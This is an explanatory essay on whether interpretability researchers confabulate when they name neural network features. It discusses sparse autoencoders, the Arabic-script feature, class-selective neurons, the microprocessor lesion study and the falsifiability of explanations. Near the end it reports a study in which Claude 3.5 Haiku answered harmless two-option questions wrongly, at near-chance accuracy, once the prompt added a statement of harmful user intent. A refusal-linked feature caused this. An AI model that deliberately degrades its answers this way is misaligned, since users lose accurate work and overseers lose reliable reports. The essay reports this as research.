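# Do researchers confabulate when they say what neural network features mean?

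## How researchers give features meanings, and what confabulating would mean

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a network can, for example, translate a sentence or recognise a dog. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, so no one can point to the lines of code that do the task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that covers a network's internal machinery, study the trained network much as an engineer would study a compiled program whose source code is missing.

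Interpretability researchers mostly report their findings in words. A researcher looks at when a part of the network becomes active, labels it "Arabic script", and later combines several such labels into an explanation of how the model does something. People now act on these explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes investigations at the AI company Anthropic into unwanted behaviour by its Claude models, and notes that they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. So it matters whether the explanations came from the evidence. Psychologists and neurologists use the term "confabulation" for a sincere explanation that did not. The standard case is a patient with a damaged memory who fills the gaps with events that never happened and believes they did. Whether interpretability researchers do anything comparable depends on what counts as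 confabulation, which is hard to settle without seeing how a feature gets its name.

### Naming one feature

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in such a list. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as firing when its value is above zero.

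Researchers can't easily give each neuron a meaning by noting what it fires on, because one neuron may fire on several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model and found a neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each thing with a different combination of neurons. These combinations rarely interfere with each other because few of the things are present at once.

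If that is right, the combination is what needs a name. Such a combination, a direction in the space of activations that researchers treat as standing for one thing, is a feature. To find features, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

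Here *x* is the list of activations at one token (512 numbers in their model), each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f*(*x*) is how strongly that feature is active on this token, and *b* is a constant offset. Training penalises both the gap between *x* and its reconstruction and the total amount of feature activity. The second penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time. Nothing in the procedure refers to meaning, and the run they examined most closely produced 4,096 numbered directions.

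To label feature 3450, for example, the researchers collect its top-activating examples, the snippets of text on which it responds most strongly. These snippets are in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Someone reads them and writes the label "Arabic script", which at this stage is a guess based on what the snippets have in common.

Increasingly, a language model interprets the features. In the now common routine that Feldhus and Kopf describe, a model receives the text fragments that most strongly activate a feature and returns a phrase such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't use these fragments. The researchers train one copy of a model to turn an activation into a passage of text and another to turn the text back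 into the activation, with a reward for accurately reconstructing the original. They acknowledge that this training does not explicitly reward faithful or interpretable text. They also find that the passages become more informative during training, and they check their main cases with independent methods.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether feature 3450 responds to Arabic script. Arabic script occupies known blocks of the character table, so they could score how likely any token was to be Arabic without relying on anyone's judgment. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% where the feature was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active. The feature did not respond to all Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different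 Arabic feature was active on those five.

All of this concerns what switches the feature on. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) separates methods that observe a network from methods that intervene in it. The distinction matters here because a feature could be active on Arabic text without affecting how the model handles it. One intervention, ablation, switches a feature off. When Bricken and colleagues set feature 3450 to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. Another intervention, steering, forces a feature's activation up or down. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from one to ten and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model continued with text that fitted the label.

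### From a label to an account

A label describes one part of a network. To explain a behaviour, researchers need to know which parts mattered on a given occasion and how they interacted.

An attribution is a score for how much each piece of the input contributed to an output. For a photograph that a network classifies as "dog", the scores might be shown as a heat map that highlights the muzzle and ears. Attributions can mislead. Olah and Jermyn point out in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that some of these methods produce strikingly structured pictures whose structure comes mostly from the photograph.

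Patching tests cause and effect more directly. In a simple example from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", copies the activation of one internal component, pastes it into a run on "the capital of France is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the component carries information that differs between the two prompts. The swap doesn't test for information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

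A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers credit with one behaviour. Feldhus and Kopf use a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, as their illustration. The prompt mentions Mary and John going to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and the model answers "Mary". The researchers who traced the circuit sorted its attention heads, components that move information from one token to another, into named classes. "Duplicate token heads" respond to the second "John", "S-inhibition heads" steer later heads away from the repeated name, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output. Each class name is a label, and the sentence that joins them is an account. An account can be wrong in more ways than a label can, because any of its labels or the links between them could be mistaken.

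Sharkey and colleagues, a group of some thirty researchers, divide the work of interpreting a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. They regard everything before validation as hypothesis, and they write that conflating hypotheses with conclusions "has regrettably been commonplace" in their own field.

### Where judgement enters

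Dictionary size is one of the choices researchers make before anyone reads a snippet, and it partly determines what features there are to name. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64 (a way of writing computer files as letters and digits) when they allowed 512 features, three when they allowed 4,096, and many more at 16,384. They also looked for a single measure of whether the autoencoder was working but never found a satisfactory one, so they relied on several signals, including their own inspection of whether the features seemed interpretable. Their judgment of what was interpretable therefore helped shape the method that produced the features.

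Researchers even disagree about whether to build a dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, call neurons sparse, predictable and concisely describable, and have AI agents write the descriptions. In 2023, by contrast, the annotator in the study by Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron a score of 0 on a 14-point rubric, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. As Cammarata believes, modern models and better tools may account for the change. But researchers still have to put activity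 into words, whether they study neurons or dictionary features.

The examples a researcher looks at also affect the meaning they give a feature. An analyst who sees only the strongest responses of feature 3450 sees almost nothing except Arabic, and can't tell that three in four tokens in the weakest range are something else. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled the whole range, and found that their interpretations fitted stronger activity better than weaker activity. The source of the text matters too. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which annotators gave the same direction dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

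Researchers then choose which features to write about. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the ones they examined in detail (Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64) because a computer can recognise those kinds of text easily. A feature for writing about fantasy games would be much harder to check. This selection does little harm to the claim that clean features exist. Olah and Jermyn make the general point with the cells Robert Hooke drew, which were real even if he also looked at hundreds of dull things and never mentioned them. But a claim about the typical feature needs broader evidence, so Bricken and colleagues also ran a wider rating exercise, in which the median slice of a feature's activity scored 12 on the same rubric.

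The least visible decision is when to stop examining a feature. Bricken and colleagues mention features that made no sense at first and that they came to understand on closer inspection. This is careful work, but it biases the results if analysts keep studying the puzzling features and don't recheck the ones that made sense at a glance. Features can then move from "no idea" to "understood" and hardly ever the other way, so the finished catalogue will look more orderly than the network is. The investigation went well when a feature didn't fire on "al-", because the researchers found a second feature that fired in precisely those gaps. They could easily have missed it, and an analyst with less data could have dismissed the gaps. Olah and Jermyn, who defend reading features by eye as a proper scientific method, concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with it.

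### What would count as confabulation

Fooling oneself covers a lot of ground, and most of it is ordinary error. An account is confabulated when four conditions hold together:

1. The narrator sincerely believes it.
2. The narrator offers it as resting on the evidence.
3. It would have come as readily had the evidence been different.
4. The narrator does not know that condition 3 holds.

The third condition matters most, and it concerns what the narrator would have said given different evidence. Let *A* be the account, *E* the evidence the narrator had, and *E*′ evidence that would not have supported *A*. The condition holds when the probability of hearing *A* is about the same given *E*′ as given *E*. A listener should care about the ratio of these two probabilities because, when it is near 1, the listener learns almost nothing from the account about which evidence the narrator saw, however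 detailed and confident the account is.

Part of an account can be confabulated while the rest is sound, so we have to apply this to each claim separately. Suppose a colleague secretly replaces the Arabic snippets with snippets from the DNA feature. Any competent analyst will now write "DNA", so the word on the label depends on the evidence. But the label usually also implies that the feature stands for one thing. If the analyst would have found a theme in any twenty snippets, even twenty drawn at random, then this second claim does not depend on the evidence. The analyst might also claim that the model uses the feature to decide which language to write in. That claim might come only from the analyst's sense of what a model ought to contain, and not from the snippets or any intervention.

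The definition applies to machine-written labels with one adjustment. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to be sincere when it produces a phrase on request, so the conditions about belief and awareness are best applied to the researchers who adopt and publish the phrase. The third condition applies unchanged, since anyone can give the labelling model different snippets and see what it writes.

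The definition excludes several things that people might loosely call making it up. Lying fails the first condition. Open conjecture, such as "this might be an Arabic feature, I've only looked at five examples", fails the second. Bluffing fails the fourth, because the researcher knows the story would have been the same whatever the data and still presents it as a finding. In an honest error, the evidence did produce the account, but that evidence was thin or unrepresentative, or the reasoning was faulty. In overclaiming, the evidence also produced an account, but the researcher then stretches it, for example from "this feature responds to Arabic script" to "the model understands Arabic". The line between overclaiming and confabulation is not sharp. A researcher who would have added the same embellishment to any result has overclaimed about the feature and confabulated the embellishment.

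### False labels and confabulated labels

None of the four conditions concerns truth, so a false or inadequate label does not prove confabulation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron fires never mentions John, so it is a badly incomplete account of what the neuron does. The omission is probably innocent, because the labelling method worked from the text that switches the neuron on, while "John" is in what the neuron contributes to the output. The label could therefore be faithful to the evidence used to produce it and still leave out the neuron's effect.

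A harder case is an account withdrawn by Cammarata, one of the researchers who first gave it, which is rare. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" in an odd combination of neurons so that later neurons could read it back out, and the circuit became the founding illustration of superposition. Cammarata now writes that nothing in the network reads that combination, and that it was the only such circuit Cammarata ever saw. If the retraction is correct, the 2019 account was false, though it was sincere and offered as based on evidence. The connections existed and the two researchers studied them, but whether they confabulated depends on whether they would have told the same story about a circuit with different connections.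 The essay doesn't mention anyone testing this. Relying on a single example that suits an attractive theory is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish confabulation. The same question applies to the replacement explanation, that the circuit shows ordinary generalisation.

A true label can also be confabulated. An analyst might be convinced that every language model must have a feature for Arabic, and might look at feature 3450 only at the weak end of its activation range, where a quarter of the tokens are Arabic. The analyst skims, sees a few familiar letters, and writes "Arabic script". The label is true, and both ablation and steering will confirm it, but it is confabulated because the analyst would have written the same thing for any feature with a little Arabic in it. That this label is correct is therefore no reason to trust the analyst's next fifty.

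The label and the labeller need separate tests, because a field could do very well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Ablation, steering and explanation scores (which measure how well a label lets someone predict when a feature responds) compare a label with the network. Testing the labeller requires changing the evidence and seeing whether the labeller's explanation changes with it. Psychologists do roughly this in experiments on choice blindness, where people often give reasons for a choice they never made.

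There are three main views about whether researchers confabulate. The first is that many accounts of features are confabulated. People can find a theme in nearly any set of snippets, so coming up with a label easily is not evidence that the network contains anything matching it. Defenders of current practice reply that a label is a hypothesis, and that what matters is whether new text and interventions can refute it, not where it came from. The third view is that the evidence may fit several incompatible accounts equally well, so even a perfect interpreter, human or machine, would have to choose one. Experiments can address the questions on which these views disagree. One is whether the same people would write equally confident labels for a network that had learned nothing. Another is whether researchers run tests that could refute a label, and drop the labels that fail. A third is whether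 two careful teams with all the same data would arrive at the same account.

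## The view that many accounts of features are confabulated

Researchers who hold this view think interpretability makes fluent stories unusually easy to produce and hard to check. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) state the view most fully in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, where they accuse their field of "illusory progress". Their examples are dated, because they wrote before anyone was labelling sparse-autoencoder features in language models and took most of their cases from image networks. But their reasoning applies to any method that ends with a person looking at something and saying what it means.

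### Intuition, pictures and hypotheses that cannot fail

Leavitt and Morcos worry first that researchers rely on intuitions that fail in high-dimensional spaces. In one or two dimensions, most points drawn from a bell curve lie near the centre, but in 512 dimensions, the size of the activations that Bricken and colleagues studied, almost every point lies about 22.6 units away from it (the square root of 512, if each dimension has a standard deviation of 1). People can't picture such spaces, so they look for something smaller to think about, such as one neuron or an image that excites it. Leavitt and Morcos accept this as a way to start, but they object when researchers never check that the method reflects the network or that the chosen example is typical.

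A striking image gives viewers a feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful, so they are tempted to skip the check. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár about an imagined neuron that responds most strongly to random static. An algorithm asked to generate the neuron's ideal input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Leavitt and Morcos advise being more sceptical the more intuitive an image feels.

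The complaint they consider most important is that many hypotheses in the field can't be falsified. They illustrate this by improving a weak hypothesis in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function is compatible with any result, since nobody has said what it would mean for it to be false. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is better, but some such neurons might turn up by chance, or exist without mattering. A third version predicts that removing selective neurons will lower accuracy. The best version also predicts where and by how much. For example, removing a curve-detecting neuron should hurt performance on round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. A rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, predicts that removing the combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing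 any single neuron. The weakest hypotheses leave room for confabulation because a researcher could give the same explanation whatever the results were, so the explanation doesn't come from the results.

Lastly, researchers inspect much of the evidence by eye. They decide how many images to look at, which ones to set aside and what counts as a match, and their expectations can bias each of these decisions. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people's descriptions of inkblots mainly reveal what was already on their minds.

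### Class-selective neurons

Their main example of a seductive story about single neurons is class selectivity. A class-selective neuron responds much more to one category of image than to the others, and is therefore very easy to talk about: this is the bedroom neuron, and the network uses it to recognise bedrooms. Researchers measure selectivity as

selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

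where *μ*max is the neuron's average activity on its favourite class and *μ*rest is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 9 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else scores 0.8.

If the story is right, removing the most selective neurons should do the most damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* by ablating units one at a time. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted damage (a correlation of 0.095). In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. The researchers warned that interpreting highly selective units may be misleading. They also noted that they measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as curves.

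Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy only fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy dropped by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms, which the average over all classes had hidden. Someone who had labelled the unit "beds" could have guessed roughly which classes would be most affected, so the label was better than it had seemed from the first test. Across the network, a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much its removal would reduce overall accuracy, but it predicted the largest drop in any single class well.

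Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, because it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with that neuron in place. It can also miss a property that several neurons duplicate. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes average selectivity, with one number setting its strength. Penalizing selectivity raised one network's accuracy by over 2%. In another, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. They also checked that the selectivity had not moved into combinations of neurons.

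The same two researchers, Morcos and Leavitt, later helped to revise this conclusion. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity through the training of a larger image network. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers. Suppressing it in those layers from the start did lasting harm, while suppressing it from the second pass onwards made little difference. In the last layers, selective units stayed important throughout. So most class-selective neurons in a trained network remain from an early stage of training, when learning depended on them.

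In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) retell the case as a warning. They write that selective neurons "were revealed to damage model performance" and turned out to be a side effect of training. Although they criticize tidy stories, their own account is tidier than the experiments because they leave out the bed unit and the last layers.

The label "beds" came from the images and described them correctly. The further claim that the network relies on such neurons was weaker. A researcher who inferred it from selectivity alone had no evidence that the neurons were important, and would have said the same of a unit whose removal changed nothing. The charge of confabulation is plausible only for that claim, and it remains an inference about how researchers reasoned, because none of these experiments studied them.

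### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Errors in an account of a neural network are hard to measure when nobody knows how the network actually works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours, and ran the standard analyses of neuroscience.

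One was a lesion study, in which they jammed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and jamming any one of another 186 stopped exactly one game. Each of those 186 does a small general job, such as forming part of a circuit that adds numbers, and only one game happened to depend on it. The chip therefore has no "Donkey Kong transistors", although the result suggests that it does.

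Jonas and Kording next looked for tuning, a match between a unit's activity and something in the world. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed. If these had been neurons, a researcher might have called them brightness cells. None of the five they showed was directly involved in setting brightness, and they suspect the match came from differences between stages of the game.

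Other analyses did no better. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers (small internal stores) affect the accumulator (which holds running results), but missed that the accumulator also affects the registers. When the researchers compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some did match the chip's clock and its memory read/write signal, but the researchers learned almost nothing from this about how the chip processes information.

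A student of electrical engineering could explain how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the parts that carry it out, stores the result and starts again. Those parts are adders and registers, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy, even with perfect data on every transistor.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is not a brain, that they only simulated the games starting up, and that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also knew the right answer, so they never believed the stories and can't have confabulated them. The stories depended partly on the data, since a different transistor would have got a different name, but the experimenters supplied the possible names. They considered a fourth game, Asteroids,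 but left it out because it didn't run reliably. If they had kept it, they would very likely have found "Asteroids transistors" too.

They settled on six patterns because, when they tried it by hand, six gave "the most interpretable results". This was harmless because they could check the results against the chip's design, but it can be a serious problem where no such check is possible. Suppose that an analysis of meaningless data gives a tidy story one time in five. An analyst who tries ten independent settings and keeps the tidiest result will get a tidy story about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Meaningful data can't produce tidy stories much more often than that, so a tidy story is very weak evidence that the data were meaningful.

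### The missing scoreboard

In most of machine learning, public benchmarks catch mistakes like this. A researcher may have a completely wrong theory of why a new training trick works, but people drop the trick if it doesn't raise accuracy on the shared test. The field can therefore progress even when researchers work quickly, with light statistics and loose explanations. Interpretability has no benchmark that measures how well someone understands a network, so researchers who bring the same habits to it lose this protection, with no sign that they have.

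Researchers can build networks whose workings are known in advance and score interpretability methods on them, much as Jonas and Kording used their chip. Such tests are useful, but a good score doesn't guarantee that a method will give a true account of an ordinary model. A network trained in the ordinary way may not have learned the algorithm its designers intended, and one forced to use a particular algorithm may not resemble the networks people want to understand.

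Peer review doesn't fill the gap either. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. Both looked credible until a third study found that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) says that a sceptic given a single claim about what a component does can't tell a researcher who found the mechanism from one who "fit a story to noise".

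Without an objective measure of success, we would expect findings to cause excitement and then fade, and some critics say this has happened. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) lists a decade of such findings and calls the returns "roughly nonexistent". That verdict now looks wrong, since Anthropic relies on interpretability when it investigates unwanted behaviour in its models. The list also mixes different kinds of disappointment. For example, Google DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders partly because they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. That result is evidence against their usefulness, but it is little evidence about whether anyone invented the labels.

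The criticism has become more technical since then. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers that make causal claims about networks and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions those claims need. A second audit, which covered thirty papers and used two human coders, had similar results, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's standards as still evolving and propose a framework for evaluating its claims. These critics mostly ask for better tests and clearer reporting, and make no claims about researchers' thought processes.

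### Misleading methods and insensitive narrators

That shift suggests an obvious reply to the whole view, which is that its cases show that methods mislead and tests are weak, not that researchers would have said the same thing whatever they saw. For example, Leavitt and Morcos report that many saliency maps, the heat maps used for attribution, barely change when the network's weights are randomised, and conclude that the methods gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear". But a researcher who looks at a map highlighting a cat's ears and says "the network looks at the ears" is describing the map accurately, and might have said something different if the map had highlighted something else.

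The reply works for anyone who took the map on trust, but less well for a field that trusted the maps because they looked right. If researchers accept a method when it highlights the ears and adjust it when it highlights the carpet, their expectations determine which evidence they keep, and they will eventually conclude that "the network looks at the ears" for almost any network. Each researcher can then report the map accurately while the field as a whole is insensitive to the evidence.

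The case studies can't show whether researchers confabulated about saliency maps, or whether they do so now about feature labels, because none of the studies changed what the researchers saw to test whether their accounts would change too.

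## The view that accounts of features are hypotheses under test

Defenders of current practice can concede that people find themes easily and that many labels start as a story someone tells after reading twenty snippets. Many discoveries start the same way. Olah and Jermyn point out that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. The discovery of cells led, many decades later, to counts of white blood cells in cancer research. Chemists knew about spectral lines, the bands of light that identify an element, before Niels Bohr realised that the lines gave information about electron orbitals. On this view, a label is a guess that should be judged by how it fares when researchers test it.

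Even if an analyst confabulates freely, the published labels can still depend on the evidence, provided that wrong labels usually fail the tests and researchers drop the ones that do. Suppose, for illustration, that only 30% of an analyst's first guesses are right, and that a test passes 95% of the right labels and 5% of the wrong ones. About 89% of the labels that pass will be right (0.285 out of 0.32). If the test instead passes 60% of the wrong labels, only about 40% of the labels that pass will be right.

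### The Arabic-script feature

The best-known example of such testing is feature 3450, which Bricken and colleagues labelled "Arabic script". They tried to establish five claims about it:

1. When the feature is active, the text is usually in Arabic script (specificity).
2. When the text is in Arabic script, the feature is usually active (sensitivity).
3. The feature affects the model's output in ways that fit the label.
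4. The feature is not simply one of the model's neurons.
5. A similar feature appears in a different model.

To test the first two, they used a computational proxy for Arabic, a formula that scores a piece of text *s* as

log( *P*(*s* | Arabic script) / *P*(*s*) )

The top of the fraction is the probability of *s* in Arabic-script text, and the bottom is its probability in the training data as a whole. A token a hundred times more common in Arabic than elsewhere gets a high positive score, and an ordinary English word gets a negative one.

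By this measure, 81% of the tokens that activated the feature were Arabic, compared with 0.13% of tokens picked at random, a ratio of about 620 to 1. If the researchers had read a theme into unrelated snippets, the two shares would have been close. The feature's weakest activations were mostly on other text, but weaker activations have less effect on the model's predictions. When the researchers weighted each activation by its strength, Arabic accounted for most of the total.

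The feature did less well on sensitivity. Over 40 million tokens, its activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Both false alarms and misses lower this number. Some of the misses occur because the model often receives one Arabic character as two tokens, and feature 3450 usually fires only on the second, while feature 3399 fires on the first.

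The evidence about the model's output is the most persuasive, because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations of one layer, not on what the model did with them afterwards. Nothing in the method forced the feature's effects to match its label. Bricken and colleagues calculated how much the feature raises or lowers the probability of each possible next token. Most probabilities barely changed, but those of a small, separate group of tokens rose sharply. These tokens were Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them.

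The researchers saw three ways this calculation could exaggerate the feature's importance. The effects might be too small to matter in practice, the feature might be active only when other features had already made Arabic tokens very unlikely, or the approximation behind the calculation might be poor. The ablation result addressed all three by showing that the model actually got worse at predicting Arabic without the feature, and the steering result was consistent with this.

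In the search for a neuron matching the feature, only one of the model's neurons had any Arabic among its top twenty examples, and it had just one snippet. The neuron whose activity best matched that of the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, only a small part of which was Arabic. An "Arabic script" label for that neuron would have failed the specificity test badly.

To test the fifth claim, the researchers trained a second model on the same text from a different random starting point. The second model's closest match to feature 3450 had a correlation of 0.91 with it and was, if anything, more specific at weak activations. This is good evidence that the feature is not an accident of one training run, but little evidence that its label is right, because a mislabeled feature would reappear in the second model just as reliably.

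The same is true of the three other features that Bricken and colleagues examined closely:

| Feature | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Each feature matches its counterpart in the other model better than it matches the researchers' definition of what it stands for. For base64, the researchers mostly blamed their definition, because it also counts hexadecimal strings (which use only the digits and the letters A to F), and the model has another feature for those. For DNA, they checked examples where the definition and the feature disagreed, and the feature had classified the text correctly in all but two. For instance, the definition missed "TGG AGT" because of the space.

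These explanations are plausible, and readers can check the DNA snippets. Still, the researchers did not count a correlation of 0.38 against the base64 label, and they named no value that would count against it. An analyst who wants to keep a label can nearly always find fault with the proxy. A more convincing test would be to remove hexadecimal strings from the proxy and see whether the correlation rises on new text.

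### Beyond the easy cases

Bricken and colleagues cherry-picked the four features in the table because they were easy to test. Of the 4,096 features in the same run, 460 were never or almost never active, and most of the remaining 3,600 or more have no formula like the one for Arabic. The researchers wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment, but human judgment is what the critics doubt. They did add safeguards, including a blinded rating of a sample of features and a control with shuffled weights.

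They also tested labels on a larger scale. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from text that activated it, and a model then used the explanation to judge whether the feature makes a given token more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. As with the Arabic feature, the explanations were based on what activates a feature, while the test concerned its effect on the output. On average, then, the machine-written labels contain some information that Claude wasn't shown, but judgments based on them were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

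They also replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer normally provides. This result isn't evidence about the labels, because it would be the same if nobody had named a single feature. To test the labels in the same way, someone would have to predict every feature's activity from its written description and run the model on the predictions. Bricken and colleagues considered this and estimated that, with 100,000 features, one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices.

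### Falsifiable by definition

Some philosophers of mechanistic interpretability include testability in their definition of the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as producing explanations that are model-level (they are about the network itself), ontic (they refer to things that really exist in it), causal-mechanistic (they give the steps by which causes produce the output) and falsifiable (evidence could prove them wrong).

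Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that networks generalise, which means that they cope with inputs they never saw in training. A network can do this only if it has picked up regularities in its training data and holds them as internal structure. The steps it carries out with that structure are the real reason for its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an ideal description of these steps the "ur-explanation", and call a researcher's explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. To check the match, the researcher uses the explanation to predict the activations at each layer, and compares these with the network's actual activations.

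On this view, an explanation must match the steps a network takes as well as its answers. Suppose a network correctly multiplies 12 by 13. One researcher thinks it adds up twelve 13s one at a time, and another thinks it adds 10 × 13 and 2 × 13. Both explanations give 156, but only the first implies that the network reaches 39 along the way, and researchers can check for that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations can be more than "confabulatory just-so stories" because they can be wrong about what happens inside the network.

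That is a good argument that true explanations exist, but it can't show that researchers find them, because a definition only determines what a term covers. If a hospital defined medicine as treatment that works, its pharmacy could still stock useless pills. Similarly, an account that no evidence could refute would not count as mechanistic interpretability, even if a paper presented it as such.

Even the Arabic case only partly meets the definition. The label "Arabic script" is falsifiable in the everyday sense, but it is far too loose to derive a whole layer's activations from. Bricken and colleagues also took no position on whether models are made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", although they thought the matches between models suggested that features have some existence beyond a single model.

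A falsifiable claim can also go untested for a long time. When Bricken and colleagues compared the two Arabic features, their effects on Arabic tokens agreed, but their effects on most other tokens were largely unrelated. The researchers guessed that these other effects were "weight interference", a by-product of fitting many features into too few neurons. Researchers at Anthropic later gave a similar explanation for connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seemed unused. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, acknowledge that the team suggested this "without further evidence". They have now trained a one-layer model in which they can score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps. Apart from work on a toy model, the original guess had gone almost three years without a test.

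Researchers come closer to the definition when they compare rival explanations. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend this for findings in general in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). A preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared explanations for a behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in a set, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. They considered whether the model had come to believe the wrong answers, and whether the attention heads that normally find the right answer had stopped doing so. They concluded that a feature linked to refusal was keeping those heads from attending to the right answer. Steering this one feature downwards raised accuracy to 93%.

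Suppressing the refusal feature was a real test of the researchers' explanation, because unchanged accuracy would have counted heavily against it. But it tested their interpretation of the feature better than it tested the mechanism they proposed. Anyone who thought the model was refusing, by whatever route, would also have expected it to answer better with a refusal feature suppressed. The claim about attention heads needs support from measurements of the heads themselves.

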